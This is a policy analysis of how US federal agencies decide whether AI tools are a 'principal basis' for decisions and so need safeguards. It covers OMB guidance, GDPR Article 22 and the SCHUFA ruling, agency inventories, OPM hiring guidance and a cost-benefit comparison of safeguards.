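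Summaries raise a different problem because the examiner cannot see the error. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish software that highlights part of the material but leaves the rest in view from software that filters it and shows the operator only a selection. A summary is a filter. It proposes no result, so it sits at level 1 for the decision, but it may leave out a note from the surgeon that could settle the claim. Someone has to compare a sample of summaries with the full files, because examiners who don't know what the tool left out can't tell whether it swayed them.

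For a fraud flag, the degree of automation depends on which decision the agency measures. Suppose software checks 10,000 people on a benefit and flags 200, and investigators find fraud in 20 cases and clear the other 180 people. Measured against final findings, the flags changed at most 20 outcomes in 10,000, or 0.2%. But the 180 people cleared faced interviews, demands for records and perhaps a suspended payment, and most of them would have faced none of this without the flag. Opening an investigation is itself a decision when it burdens the person. The agency should measure that decision separately, among the people flagged, because the effect on 200 people would barely show in an average over all 10,000.

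Acceptance figures are a poor substitute for the outcome-change rate. Examiners in two offices might each accept 98 out of 100 recommendations from a tool. In one office, they would have reached the same result unaided in all 98 cases, so the outcome-change rate is zero. In the other, they would have done so in only 90 and went along with the tool in the other eight, so the rate is 8%. The design of the screen can push an office towards the higher rate. If the software preselects a refusal and requires written reasons only from examiners who depart from it, disagreeing takes ten minutes instead of one click. The system is at level 5 in all these cases. An agency cannot distinguish agreement from habit using its own logs, but experiments on deference to AI advice try to separate the two.

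An AI agent, which is software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal without waiting for instructions at each one, can combine all these problems. It might request hospital records, choose which missing ones to follow up, summarise them, compare them with the listed impairments and draft a refusal. The examiner then opens a finished file and approves it, which is level 5 again. If each of the five steps alone would change 2% of outcomes, and the effects are independent and never cancel out, the agent changes about 9.6% of outcomes (1 − 0.98⁵).

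An agency that assessed the steps as five separate tools would record five small effects. OMB's requirements apply to the AI function rather than the whole information system, so an agency could treat the chain as one function or as five. A better test is to have people handle a sample of claims from the start, without the agent. Even a comparison with the full file would not be enough, because the file would lack the hospital's records if the agent never requested them.

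### Article 22 and "solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions. Organisations may fully automate a decision if that is necessary for a contract or if the person explicitly consents, but the person can then demand human intervention and contest the result. EU or national law can also authorise fully automated decisions, with suitable safeguards, and this exception matters most to public agencies.

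Article 22 considers a decision's effects only if the decision is solely automated. In the worked example, it would cover the payment calculator, which would need a basis in law. On a literal reading, it would not cover the evidence tool, however many awards were lost because of it. The threshold for "solely automated" falls roughly between levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale, so an organisation might hope to escape the rule by adding an employee who clicks "approve." European data protection authorities had warned in guidance that a token human role would not be enough, but the London barristers' chambers Cloisters notes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that the word "solely" had long been a concern.

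That ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), came from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). It concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay debts. A lender turned down an applicant because of a SCHUFA score. The applicant then asked SCHUFA to explain how it had reached the score and to erase data, as Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

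The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two arguments behind this. The first was the referring German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases." The second was that people would otherwise be left with a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about its logic. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to provide this information, and the bank could not have done so because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

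According to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so nobody has to invoke it. An opt-out, by contrast, protects only people who know about it and use it. The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring, according to Michalsons, another law firm.

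SCHUFA shifted the focus of Article 22 from who signs a decision to what influences it, but the Court relied on how consistently banks followed the score, which resembles an acceptance rate. If a bank's own checks would have led it to refuse the same people, it would still have followed the score almost every time, even though the score changed none of its decisions. However, a regulator can measure consistency from the bank's records without an experiment, and could also use it to identify officials who approve recommendations by default. Consistency would be much less useful for assessing the evidence tool, which gives examiners no recommendation to follow. The Court put no number on "strongly". Its ruling also concerned contracts, so another court would have to extend the reasoning to a refused benefit.

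The Court returned to credit scoring in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case that began when a mobile phone company refused someone a contract. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used in their case, and that a complex formula is not enough. An organisation might meet this duty by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation helps someone contest a score, but it does not show what a human decision-maker would have done without the score.

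### Attempts to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would have loosened Article 22. The proposal would have presented fully automated decisions as allowed under certain conditions, whereas the existing text starts from a right not to be subject to them. AK Europa objected that this moved away from the general ban.

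The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted the change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the governments' first draft appeared to drop the new structure. The Council's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions.

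The Council's drafts did keep one of the Commission's clarifications, that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The version the Council of the EU (2026) discussed in May adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. A June note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), recorded no further changes to this provision.

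The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). In June, two committees of the European Parliament had published a joint draft report that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Talks between the two institutions cannot start until Parliament agrees its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), which is expected in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Article 22 therefore remained unamended in late 2026. If the clarification about contracts becomes law, it will matter more to lenders than to benefits agencies, because the agencies decide claims under statute.

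## How agencies have applied the principal-basis test

US agencies have had to decide what counts as a "principal basis" without a definition or an agreed way to measure a tool's influence. The main public record of their decisions is the 2025 inventories, which OMB combined into one file in April 2026. Agencies classified similar tools differently, and often kept a tool out of the high-impact category, reasoning that it only supports an official's decision.

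### What the 2025 inventories record

AI Analytics rebuilt its count from OMB's file and found 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3% of the 3,611 reported. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives the same total. Nearly half of the 445 belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

| Agency | Uses reported | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
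| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Social Security Administration | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

Agencies also listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made 49 of these findings, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. DHS cleared almost as many uses as the 55 it kept in the category. The other agencies together cleared about one use for every six they kept.

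The high-impact share was lower in 2025 than in 2024, when agencies flagged 351 uses, or 16.5%, as affecting rights or safety. Part of the drop comes from NASA, whose reported uses rose from 18 to 425. A spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that NASA had begun to include research projects it had left out before. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

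Following the same tools from one year to the next better shows whether agencies changed their minds. Brookings could match just over 1,000 uses by agency and name. Most classifications stayed the same after the change of administration. Agencies kept the label on 175 of the uses they had flagged in 2024, removed it from 32, and added it to eight others. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, and the downgrades included software that helps FBI field offices triage threats. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the tool was not a principal basis for a decision.

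Agencies published little about safeguards, even for high-impact uses. AI Analytics counts 16 high-impact uses with an established appeal process and 78 with one in progress. Agencies marked appeals as not applicable for another 34 and left the field blank for 317. A blank does not prove that an agency skipped the work, and many of these tools were not yet in operation. But Brookings found that even among deployed high-impact uses, more than 85% lacked some of the required information.

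### Two high-impact uses at the health department

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported more AI uses than any other agency and labelled two of them high-impact. Both check identity: one would vet adults who apply to care for an unaccompanied child, and the other supports staff who handle eligibility for health programmes. HHS listed both as not yet deployed, although it wrote that a contractor had begun using the eligibility tool in 2024.

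HHS had flagged only four uses the year before, and FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found that none of them kept the label. Two belonged to the office that cares for unaccompanied children:

- **Family separation records.** Customs and Border Protection (CBP) must send HHS certain details about the parents when officers separate a child from them. The details arrive as free text, sometimes incomplete, and HHS staff had tracked them "manually and inconsistently." A Palantir tool now extracts the details and checks for gaps. HHS presumed it to be high-impact, then determined that it was not because it is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and its output is not a principal basis for a decision.
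- **Reports about children's safety.** HHS receives hundreds of forms a day raising concerns about children it has released from its care. In 2024 it described a tool that would recommend which forms staff should handle first. A very similar 2025 entry mentions only extracting data and checking completeness, and HHS gave much the same reason for clearing it.

The other two were tools for reviewing applications to health workforce programmes. One would use generative AI to read scholarship essays and "do the first cut at scoring." The other would review documents that determine whether a clinic or other site can employ programme members. HHS did not list either tool as high-impact or presumed high-impact. For the scholarship tool, this may be because OMB removed student aid from the presumed list, but the definition of high-impact still covers access to education, and a first score can determine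 whose essay gets a careful reading.

HHS's reason is more convincing for some of these tools than others. If the safety-report tool really no longer ranks reports, a downgrade could be right. Extracting data from separation records could also improve on inconsistent tracking by hand. However, the tool might record the wrong parent or miss a sentence in the notice, and staff would notice only if they checked the original text. HHS does not mention in its published reason whether they do.

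HHS's low count of high-impact uses is surprising given the department's work. Brookings classes 89 of HHS's uses as health and medical services, compared with 166 at VA, and OMB's definition expressly covers human health. VA's high-impact list includes a tool for summarising clinical data, according to GovExec (2026). A clinician presumably still decides on the treatment, so VA does not seem to exclude a tool from the category just because a human makes the decision. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions about its process.

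### Alerts and addresses in immigration enforcement

Two tools that DHS cleared show how much the test's result depends on which decision an agency considers. The first is a set of border surveillance towers made by the defence company Anduril. Software in each tower detects moving objects, estimates whether one is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. DHS considers the software outside the category because, in its view, it only alerts agents to the presence of something it was trained to recognise.

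Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, disputes this in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. Froude points out that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. This argument is strong if the relevant decision is where to send officers, but weaker if it is whether to arrest someone, since an agent at the scene can see whether the alert was right and consider other facts.

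Froude also argues that nobody can review an AI output without being influenced by it. Even if true, this would not settle the classification, because OMB's test requires more than some influence. If any influence were enough, nearly every tool an official looks at would qualify.

The second tool is ELITE, a Palantir product that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to extract addresses from warrants and criminal records. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS cleared it because its outputs are "limited to normalized address data." Officers review the leads before they act. But if the software links a warrant to a former address, immigration officers could visit the family who now live there. That risk depends on how carefully officers check the leads, which DHS's description of the output does not cover.

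### What changed after the April 2026 deadline

Several agencies changed their inventories around the compliance deadline of 3 April 2026, according to FedScoop. Some added detail about safeguards, and some removed the high-impact label.

DHS published its update in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. DHS had filled in most of the missing information about safeguards for its high-impact uses. It had also moved some tools out of reach of those safeguards:

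| Tool | Change | Explanation and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBP identity app for travellers | High-impact to presumed but determined not | No reason given; CBP erased the safeguard entries |
| Visa database search with facial recognition | High-impact to presumed but determined not | DHS called it an advanced search function, not a principal basis |
| ICE licence plate reader | Deployed to pilot | No reason given; ICE deleted safeguard entries that had read "in-progress" |
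| Airport security "Answer Engine" | Raised to high-impact | Safeguards described; DHS marked appeals as not applicable |
| ICE "Hurricane Score" | Retired | ICE had used it since 2019 to rate the risk that a person would abscond |

The CBP app is the most troubling of these because OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of each such finding and its justification. The blank entry does not meet that requirement unless CBP published a summary elsewhere or had a legal reason to withhold it. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a technology policy non-profit, objected that CBP had done the safeguard work and then deleted the evidence.

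ICE had been operating the licence plate reader since September 2025, so relabelling it as a pilot could have exempted a working system from the minimum practices. The new label could also reflect a real cutback, but the inventory does not include enough information to tell.

The update also contains evidence that classification can work. DHS reclassified the airport tool as high-impact. Bowman praised the DHS entry for a translation tool used in immigration interviews because it set out the risks and how ICE reduces them, though the translation tool had been running for a year before DHS listed it as deployed. The Hurricane Score's retirement may have been unrelated to the deadline. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score had not helped ICE as the agency had hoped.

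*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October DHS adopted a new AI policy that lets its Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in the department's directive, including its bans on certain uses. A department's directive cannot relax OMB's memorandum, so OMB's conditions for waiving a minimum practice should still apply. But the Chief AI Officer alone can now lift protections that DHS had added itself.

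### How the personnel office applies the test to hiring

The most detailed official reading of "principal basis" comes from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy. OPM's director sent it to agencies in August in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026). OPM consulted OMB, but the views are OPM's own, and each agency still has to make its own determinations.

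OPM's test has three parts. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the work product, the AI output is generally not a principal basis. The official's own work then supplies the justification for the decision. OPM applies this to seven groups of hiring tasks:

| Task for the AI | Usually outside the category if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Draft position descriptions and job announcements | An official reviews, revises and adopts the draft | The official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
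| Draft job requirements, scoring plans and interview questions | Officials also validate the draft against the job's actual duties | Nobody documents that validation before the material is used |
| Screen résumés and eligibility documents | An official considers the whole application and justifies the result from it | Officials in practice approve the output without reading the record |
| Propose rejections or explain why candidates match | The official records an independent conclusion that cites the application | The official's reasons merely restate the AI's |
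| Rate, rank or score candidates | Each score traces to the scoring plan and the candidate's answers, and an official can check it | Nobody can trace or review how the AI reached the score |
| Check a file before the final offer | The AI flags possible gaps and staff verify them in the documents | The output influences a candidate's rating, ranking or eligibility |
| Analyse completed hiring | The results are aggregate and decide nobody's application | An agency reuses them for one person, which needs a new assessment |

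OPM accepts that screening, proposing rejections and scoring are on OMB's presumed list. For those tasks the agency has to document why the presumption does not hold.

OPM calls the inquiry "functional, not formal" and tells agencies to look for what actually justified the decision. An AI output can therefore be the principal basis for a decision that an official signed. Suppose a tool reports that an applicant for a nursing post lacks the required year of specialised experience. If the official copies that sentence into the file and signs it, the justification came from the AI and the use is high-impact. If the official instead reads the résumé, adds up the dates and finds only eight months of specialised experience, the justification came from the résumé.

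OPM's approach is consistent with OMB's statement in M-25-21 that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, because OPM does not treat oversight as an automatic exemption. It relies on a footnote in which OMB accepts that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without being a principal basis for the decision.

In practice, though, whether the safeguards apply now depends on the quality of human review, which the safeguards are partly meant to test. An agency that expects its officials to read every résumé can leave the tool outside the category, and then it doesn't have to test the tool in realistic conditions or train the officials who use it. If the officials only skim the résumés, the agency's determination was wrong from the start. OPM partly anticipates this by telling agencies to check accuracy by sampling and to revisit a determination if audits show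 that the review is not working as documented.

The reasons an official gives for a decision may also not be what caused it. An official who has already read that an applicant falls short may look for dates that support that conclusion and cite them accurately, yet would have counted a disputed job in the applicant's favour without the tool. The file would still look like the official's independent judgment. OPM tries to prevent this by requiring that the official would reach the same conclusion from the original documents, which is close to requiring an outcome-change rate of zero. But OPM does not ask agencies to measure that rate by giving some officials the files without the AI output.

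The gap is widest for scoring. An official can check a score for years of experience against the plan, but scoring the quality of a written answer takes judgment, on which two competent officials might differ. An official may find the AI's score of 82 reasonable and certify it, even though they might have given 74 unaided. ICE had classified its own résumé scorer, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, as high-impact before retiring it.

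### The model determination

OPM also supplies text that an official can adapt to notify the Chief AI Officer. The official names the tool and the task, states whether the use is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, and describes how the workflow keeps the output from being a principal basis. The official then ticks a box for high-impact or not high-impact and adds a "concise explanation." A request to waive a safeguard must go in a separate document.

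The form requires more than HHS and DHS published, because an agency must describe a workflow, not just state that the tool supports a human. But it has no field for results, such as how often officials disagreed with the tool or how many applications they opened, so an agency could complete it before anyone had used the tool.

Some protections apply however the official classifies the AI use. Agencies must verify that AI-assisted ratings correctly apply veterans' preference, that the process is accessible to disabled applicants, and that each hiring action can be audited. Applicants found ineligible must still be able to seek reconsideration. Together with sampling and traceable records, these conditions resemble a middle tier between no safeguards and the full set. However, OPM states that it does not intend to impose stricter requirements than M-25-21, so the parts of this tier that go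 beyond existing law are closer to advice than to duties.

### Overcaution or a loophole

OPM wrote the memo because it thought agencies were applying the high-impact label too readily. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr, OPM's chief information officer, writes that agencies often assumed any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and applicants may take another job while they wait. Starr also writes that incentives discourage personnel officers from trying new tools, because they risk being accused of misusing AI while the benefits of faster hiring go to other parts of the agency.

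In Alder (2026), *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT welcomed the memo's clear instructions but worried that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome and still escape the safeguards. His main example was evaluating individual applicants, where AI can summarise and assess a candidate and recommend a result.

Both sides agree that a high-impact label does not bar an agency from using a tool. They disagree about whether testing, impact assessments and monitoring are worth the delay, and Starr does not estimate how many days these would add or how many days AI would save. OPM's conditions require an official to consider every whole application, which limits how much time AI can save in screening. An agency that saves most of the screening time is probably no longer meeting those conditions.

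Friedler told FedScoop that it can be "really hard to tell" whether an output is a principal basis. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question would cover the résumé tools, the border towers and ELITE. It would also cover character recognition, so it would work better in a rule with light duties for minor roles than in one that imposes every duty at once.

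### An inspector general disputes a classification

The inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) has challenged the agency's view that a tool is not high-impact. In January 2026, SBA signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. SBA managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed in an advisory published in September (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). SBA had also left the pilot out of its inventory.

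The inspector general has the better argument if a flag leads to action against a borrower before anyone has fully investigated. SBA's position is easier to defend if investigators treat a flag only as a reason to look and build each case from loan records. The stakes are high because SBA has suspended more than 150,000 borrowers linked to $10 billion in suspected fraud (Smith, 2026, *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud*), though it is unclear how many of them Palantir's software flagged.

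SBA could have tried the software under OMB's exemption for small pilots without denying that the use was high-impact, but it had few of the procedures needed to certify and track a pilot. It published its first inventory only in March 2026. Its officials could not explain to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, why it had not published earlier ones. GAO (2026) attributes this to the officials' lack of records and to staff turnover. The inspector general found that SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board.

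SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses. Accepting that recommendation does not by itself reclassify the Palantir tool, whose use SBA had already expanded in July.

### What the inventories cannot show

Because agencies classify their own AI uses, a low count may mean that an agency has few risky tools or that it reads the definition narrowly. FedScoop could not tell from HHS's entries whether the department had misclassified anything. The number of uses labeled high-impact is also an imperfect measure of how careful an agency is. NASA told FedScoop that it had completed an impact assessment for every use, though it labels only one high-impact. VA labels 215, but Friedler found that it published less about protecting veterans than it had the year before.

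Tools are also hard to track over time because HHS gave its entries no unique identifiers, as FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'* notes. A renamed tool can therefore look new. The changed entry for child safety reports could describe a different tool, a narrower version of the old one, or the same tool in different words.

Some uses never appear in the public inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report common commercial products together instead of one by one. Brookings notes that the inventories also leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. Other omissions are harder to justify. Records released in a lawsuit show that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed only 23,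 according to Lawfare. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that DHS's inspector general separately found 66 uses that the department had left off its public inventory without a formal justification.

Audits of the inventories have mostly checked whether the entries are complete and accurate, not whether the classifications are right. In an earlier review, GAO found that DHS did not verify whether its entries were AI, and that one of the two listed cybersecurity uses was not. In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's new inventory contained the required information. But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. EconoTimes summarises their concern as a lack of the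 detail the public needs to judge a system's risks.

A complete entry can still contain little useful information. Since May 2025, ICE agents have used Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records. DHS labels it high-impact, but in January 2026 ICE had not finished its impact assessment or set up an appeal process. By June, DHS reported that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." It published no monitoring results or error rate. ICE stated that it does not test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates.

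## The argument for matching safeguards to risk

Four weeks after OMB published its draft in November 2023, it received a letter on the letterhead of Stanford RegLab, a research group that works with agencies on data and AI. Six people signed it, all in an individual capacity:

- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court
- Daniel Ho, RegLab's director
- Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer
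- Amy Perez, who had worked on unemployment insurance at the Department of Labor
- Kit Rodolfa, RegLab's research director
- Gerald Ray, a former appeals judge at the Social Security Administration (SSA)

They knew these programmes from the inside. But RegLab also tries out AI with agencies, so heavier rules could have slowed its own projects.

The signatories supported much of the draft, including Chief AI Officers and testing in real-world conditions. They objected to applying every minimum practice to any AI output that affects a government benefit. Their argument has six premises:

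1. Benefit programmes differ so much in volume and stakes that uniform procedures cannot suit them all.
2. Agencies can use AI at many points in a programme, and in many of the most promising uses a person still issues the decision.
3. Many programmes already let people appeal to a human reviewer.
4. Extra procedures take staff time and delay improvements.
5. Cautious officials will not use the exemptions that OMB offers.
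6. Existing systems are often slow and inaccurate, so delaying improvements also harms people.

They conclude that agencies should match procedures to the risk of each AI use, and that OMB should narrow the category of uses that require the full set of procedures.

The draft's list of presumed uses covered "government benefits or services" without defining them. The signatories point out that this could include a campsite permit, the postage a clerk charges for a package, a research grant of a few thousand dollars, a food import inspection and an unemployment claim. Losing unemployment pay can leave a family without a home, a far greater harm than a holiday spoiled by losing a campsite. The campsite example is a stronger objection to the list than to the draft's definition, which required a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect." An agency could have shown that a campsite permit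 has no such effect, but the list made it the agency's job to show this.

To support the second premise, the signatories describe the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), where people still typed in digits from paper tax returns in 2023, although software had been able to read digits for decades. They blame this manual entry for a backlog of 10.2 million returns. The signatories also feared that agencies would choose formal rulemaking, which the draft mentioned as a way to consult the public. Their evidence on the burden of safeguards includes a Government Accountability Office finding that major regulations took about four years on average in its case studies.

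The fifth premise is that officials have an incentive to apply every procedure, since doing so rarely exposes them to scrutiny or sanctions, while exempting a tool may if something goes wrong. The signatories cite a case from Pahlka's book in which the government put outdated software on modern GPS satellites because officials had misread an offhand example in policy guidance as a requirement.

### What the signatories asked OMB to change

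Some of the requested edits involved only a word or two. The final memorandum includes changes along the lines of most of the requests, though often with different wording.

| Subject | OMB's draft | The letter's request | OMB's final text, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between AI output and decision | "a basis" | "the principal basis" | "a principal basis" |
| Influence that triggers the presumption | "control or meaningfully influence" | "control or substantially influence" | Control or "significantly" influence |
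| Benefits on the presumed list | All government benefits or services | "Significant" ones, or a narrower definition | "Critical" ones |
| Group disparities the agency cannot fix | Do not use the AI | Allow the AI if it reduces existing disparities | Stop using it for decisions if the agency cannot adequately address the risk of unlawful discrimination |
| Negative feedback from affected groups | Consider not using the AI | Consider what the feedback implies | Do not use the AI if the agency finds it would do more harm than good |

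The match does not show that the letter caused the changes. Nextgov/FCW's *Experts warn that OMB's AI guidance could slow federal adoption* reported similar objections from the US Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups. One of the trade groups, the Information Technology Industry Council, complained that OMB was "defining virtually all applications as high-risk." Suher Adi of the Software and Information Industry Association, another of the trade groups, wanted OMB to exclude AI that was "incidental or ancillary" to a decision. OMB attributed its edits to "some commenters" without naming them. It also chose "a principal basis," which is broader than the signatories' "the principal basis."

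### Mathews v. Eldridge

The signatories take their legal principle from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1976. George Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when SSA stopped them on the ground that he was no longer disabled. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. The Court disagreed. It held that a written process before the cut-off and a full hearing afterwards were enough, after weighing three factors:

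1. The private interest that the government's action affects.
2. The risk that existing procedures will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of further safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge's income mattered, but the Court thought people on disability benefits were usually less desperate than people on welfare, because disability benefits do not depend on financial need. It also thought early hearings would prevent few errors, because written medical reports were fairly reliable, and would be expensive to hold for everyone. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before a state could cut off welfare. People in different programmes could therefore be entitled to different procedures.

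This supports making process depend on risk, but it does not settle the dispute over OMB's draft. *Mathews* concerns the minimum that the Constitution requires, and OMB can ask agencies to do more. The Court also judged procedures by how they work in most cases, not in rare exceptions, so the government may apply one rule to a whole class of cases. The signatories criticise OMB's "binary rule" for ignoring the lesson of *Mathews*, but such a rule could be consistent with that lesson if the uses within the category carried similar risks. The draft's weakness was that its category could include both character recognition and automatic refusals.

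### When a safeguard is worth its cost

The second and third *Mathews* factors suggest a simple calculation. A safeguard is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost:

harm prevented = cases × rate of harmful errors × share of errors prevented × loss per error

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 disability claims a year and is considering safeguards for two tools. Misreadings by a character recognition tool lead to five wrongful refusals a year, while an eligibility model that recommends outcomes causes 2,000. Each wrongful refusal costs the claimant $20,000 in lost payments and expenses before an appeal corrects it. These numbers are invented to show the method.

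The agency could have an employee check the tool's output against the original file in every claim. At 30 minutes a claim and $60 an hour, this would cost $30 a claim, or $3 million a year. Suppose it prevents half of the wrongful refusals. The agency could instead test the tool on a sample of files once a year and fix the faults it finds. This would cost $20,000 a year and prevent 40% of the wrongful refusals.

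| | Character recognition | Eligibility model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals a year | 5 | 2,000 |
| Total harm | $100,000 | $40 million |
| Harm prevented by checking every file, for $3 million | $50,000 | $20 million |
| Harm prevented by a sample test, for $20,000 | $40,000 | $16 million |

Checking every file is clearly worthwhile for the eligibility model, but for character recognition it costs 60 times as much as the harm it prevents. The sample test is worthwhile for both tools. One safeguard can therefore be worthwhile for a tool when another is not, and a rule that requires both or neither will make the wrong choice about one of them for character recognition.

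The file check breaks even when a tool causes wrongful refusals in 0.3% of claims ($30 ÷ (0.5 × $20,000)), or 300 in 100,000. If claimants never recover their losses and each error costs $270,000, the typical lifetime value of a successful disability claim, the threshold falls to about 22 in 100,000. Character recognition would still fall below that with five errors per 100,000 claims, but not with 25. An agency would find it hard to tell which error rate was right without testing the software, so it needs at least a basic test before it can justify leaving out other safeguards.

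The calculation also counts all dollars equally, though losing $20,000 matters far more to someone with no other income than to an agency. It leaves out delay, which counts against safeguards. Checking every file would take 50,000 staff hours a year, and other claimants would wait longer unless the agency hired more people. The signatories' main worry is that the expense could lead the agency to drop a useful tool, which would leave claimants facing any errors the tool would have prevented.

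A total can also hide who bears the harm. Upturn (2023), a non-profit that studies technology and discrimination, describes research on models for choosing which taxpayers to audit. When a model predicted whether someone had underpaid at all, it selected a disproportionate number of Black and lower-income taxpayers. When it predicted how much they had underpaid, the selection shifted towards higher-income and white taxpayers. An average error figure would not have shown this difference. The IRS does not systematically collect data on race, so the researchers had to estimate it from names and addresses.

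Some safeguards matter even if they rarely change an outcome. The ACLU (2023), a civil liberties organisation, wanted OMB to make explanations mandatory and quoted *Goldberg* on a decision-maker's duty to "state the reasons for his determination." A person who loses an income has a claim to know why, even if the explanation doesn't lead to a successful appeal. Explanations can also reveal errors that nobody has counted. In Idaho, a formula cut some people's Medicaid benefits by more than 30%, and officials could not explain the results. The ACLU's Idaho affiliate had to sue to learn that the system was a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet with hidden cells, which staff had never validated or audited.

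### What the baseline figures measure

The signatories' case against delay depends on how badly the existing systems work. They write that human decisions on eligibility for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food, "exhibit errors 44% of the time." They link this figure to the US Department of Agriculture's case and procedural error rate. *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, explains that the rate covers only cases in which a state denied, suspended or ended a household's benefits, and leaves out approvals.

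The error rate also counts procedural mistakes, as well as wrong decisions. A state that correctly refuses a household whose income is too high still makes an error if it sends the notice late or omits required wording. The department added the checks on notices in fiscal 2012, when it stopped using the name "negative error rate," according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *New Threshold for State Submittal of CAPER Corrective Action Plans* (2016).

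The 44% is therefore the share of refusals and cut-offs with at least one mistake in the decision or the procedure. The national rate was still almost the same in fiscal 2023, at 44.52% (USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2024)). State rates vary widely. For fiscal 2022, USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* lists 11% for Idaho and 80% for the District of Columbia. One badly worded template could put an error in every refusal a state sends, so a high rate may have little to do with caseworkers' judgment.

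Pahlka gave a more useful figure in testimony to a Senate committee in January 2024. She said that one in six SNAP eligibility determinations was substantively incorrect, and that the rate was 44% only if procedural errors were included. Her one in six probably refers to refusals and cut-offs, since the 44% does. A 17% chance that a refusal is wrong is still alarming enough to support the premise, though it is well under half the figure in the letter.

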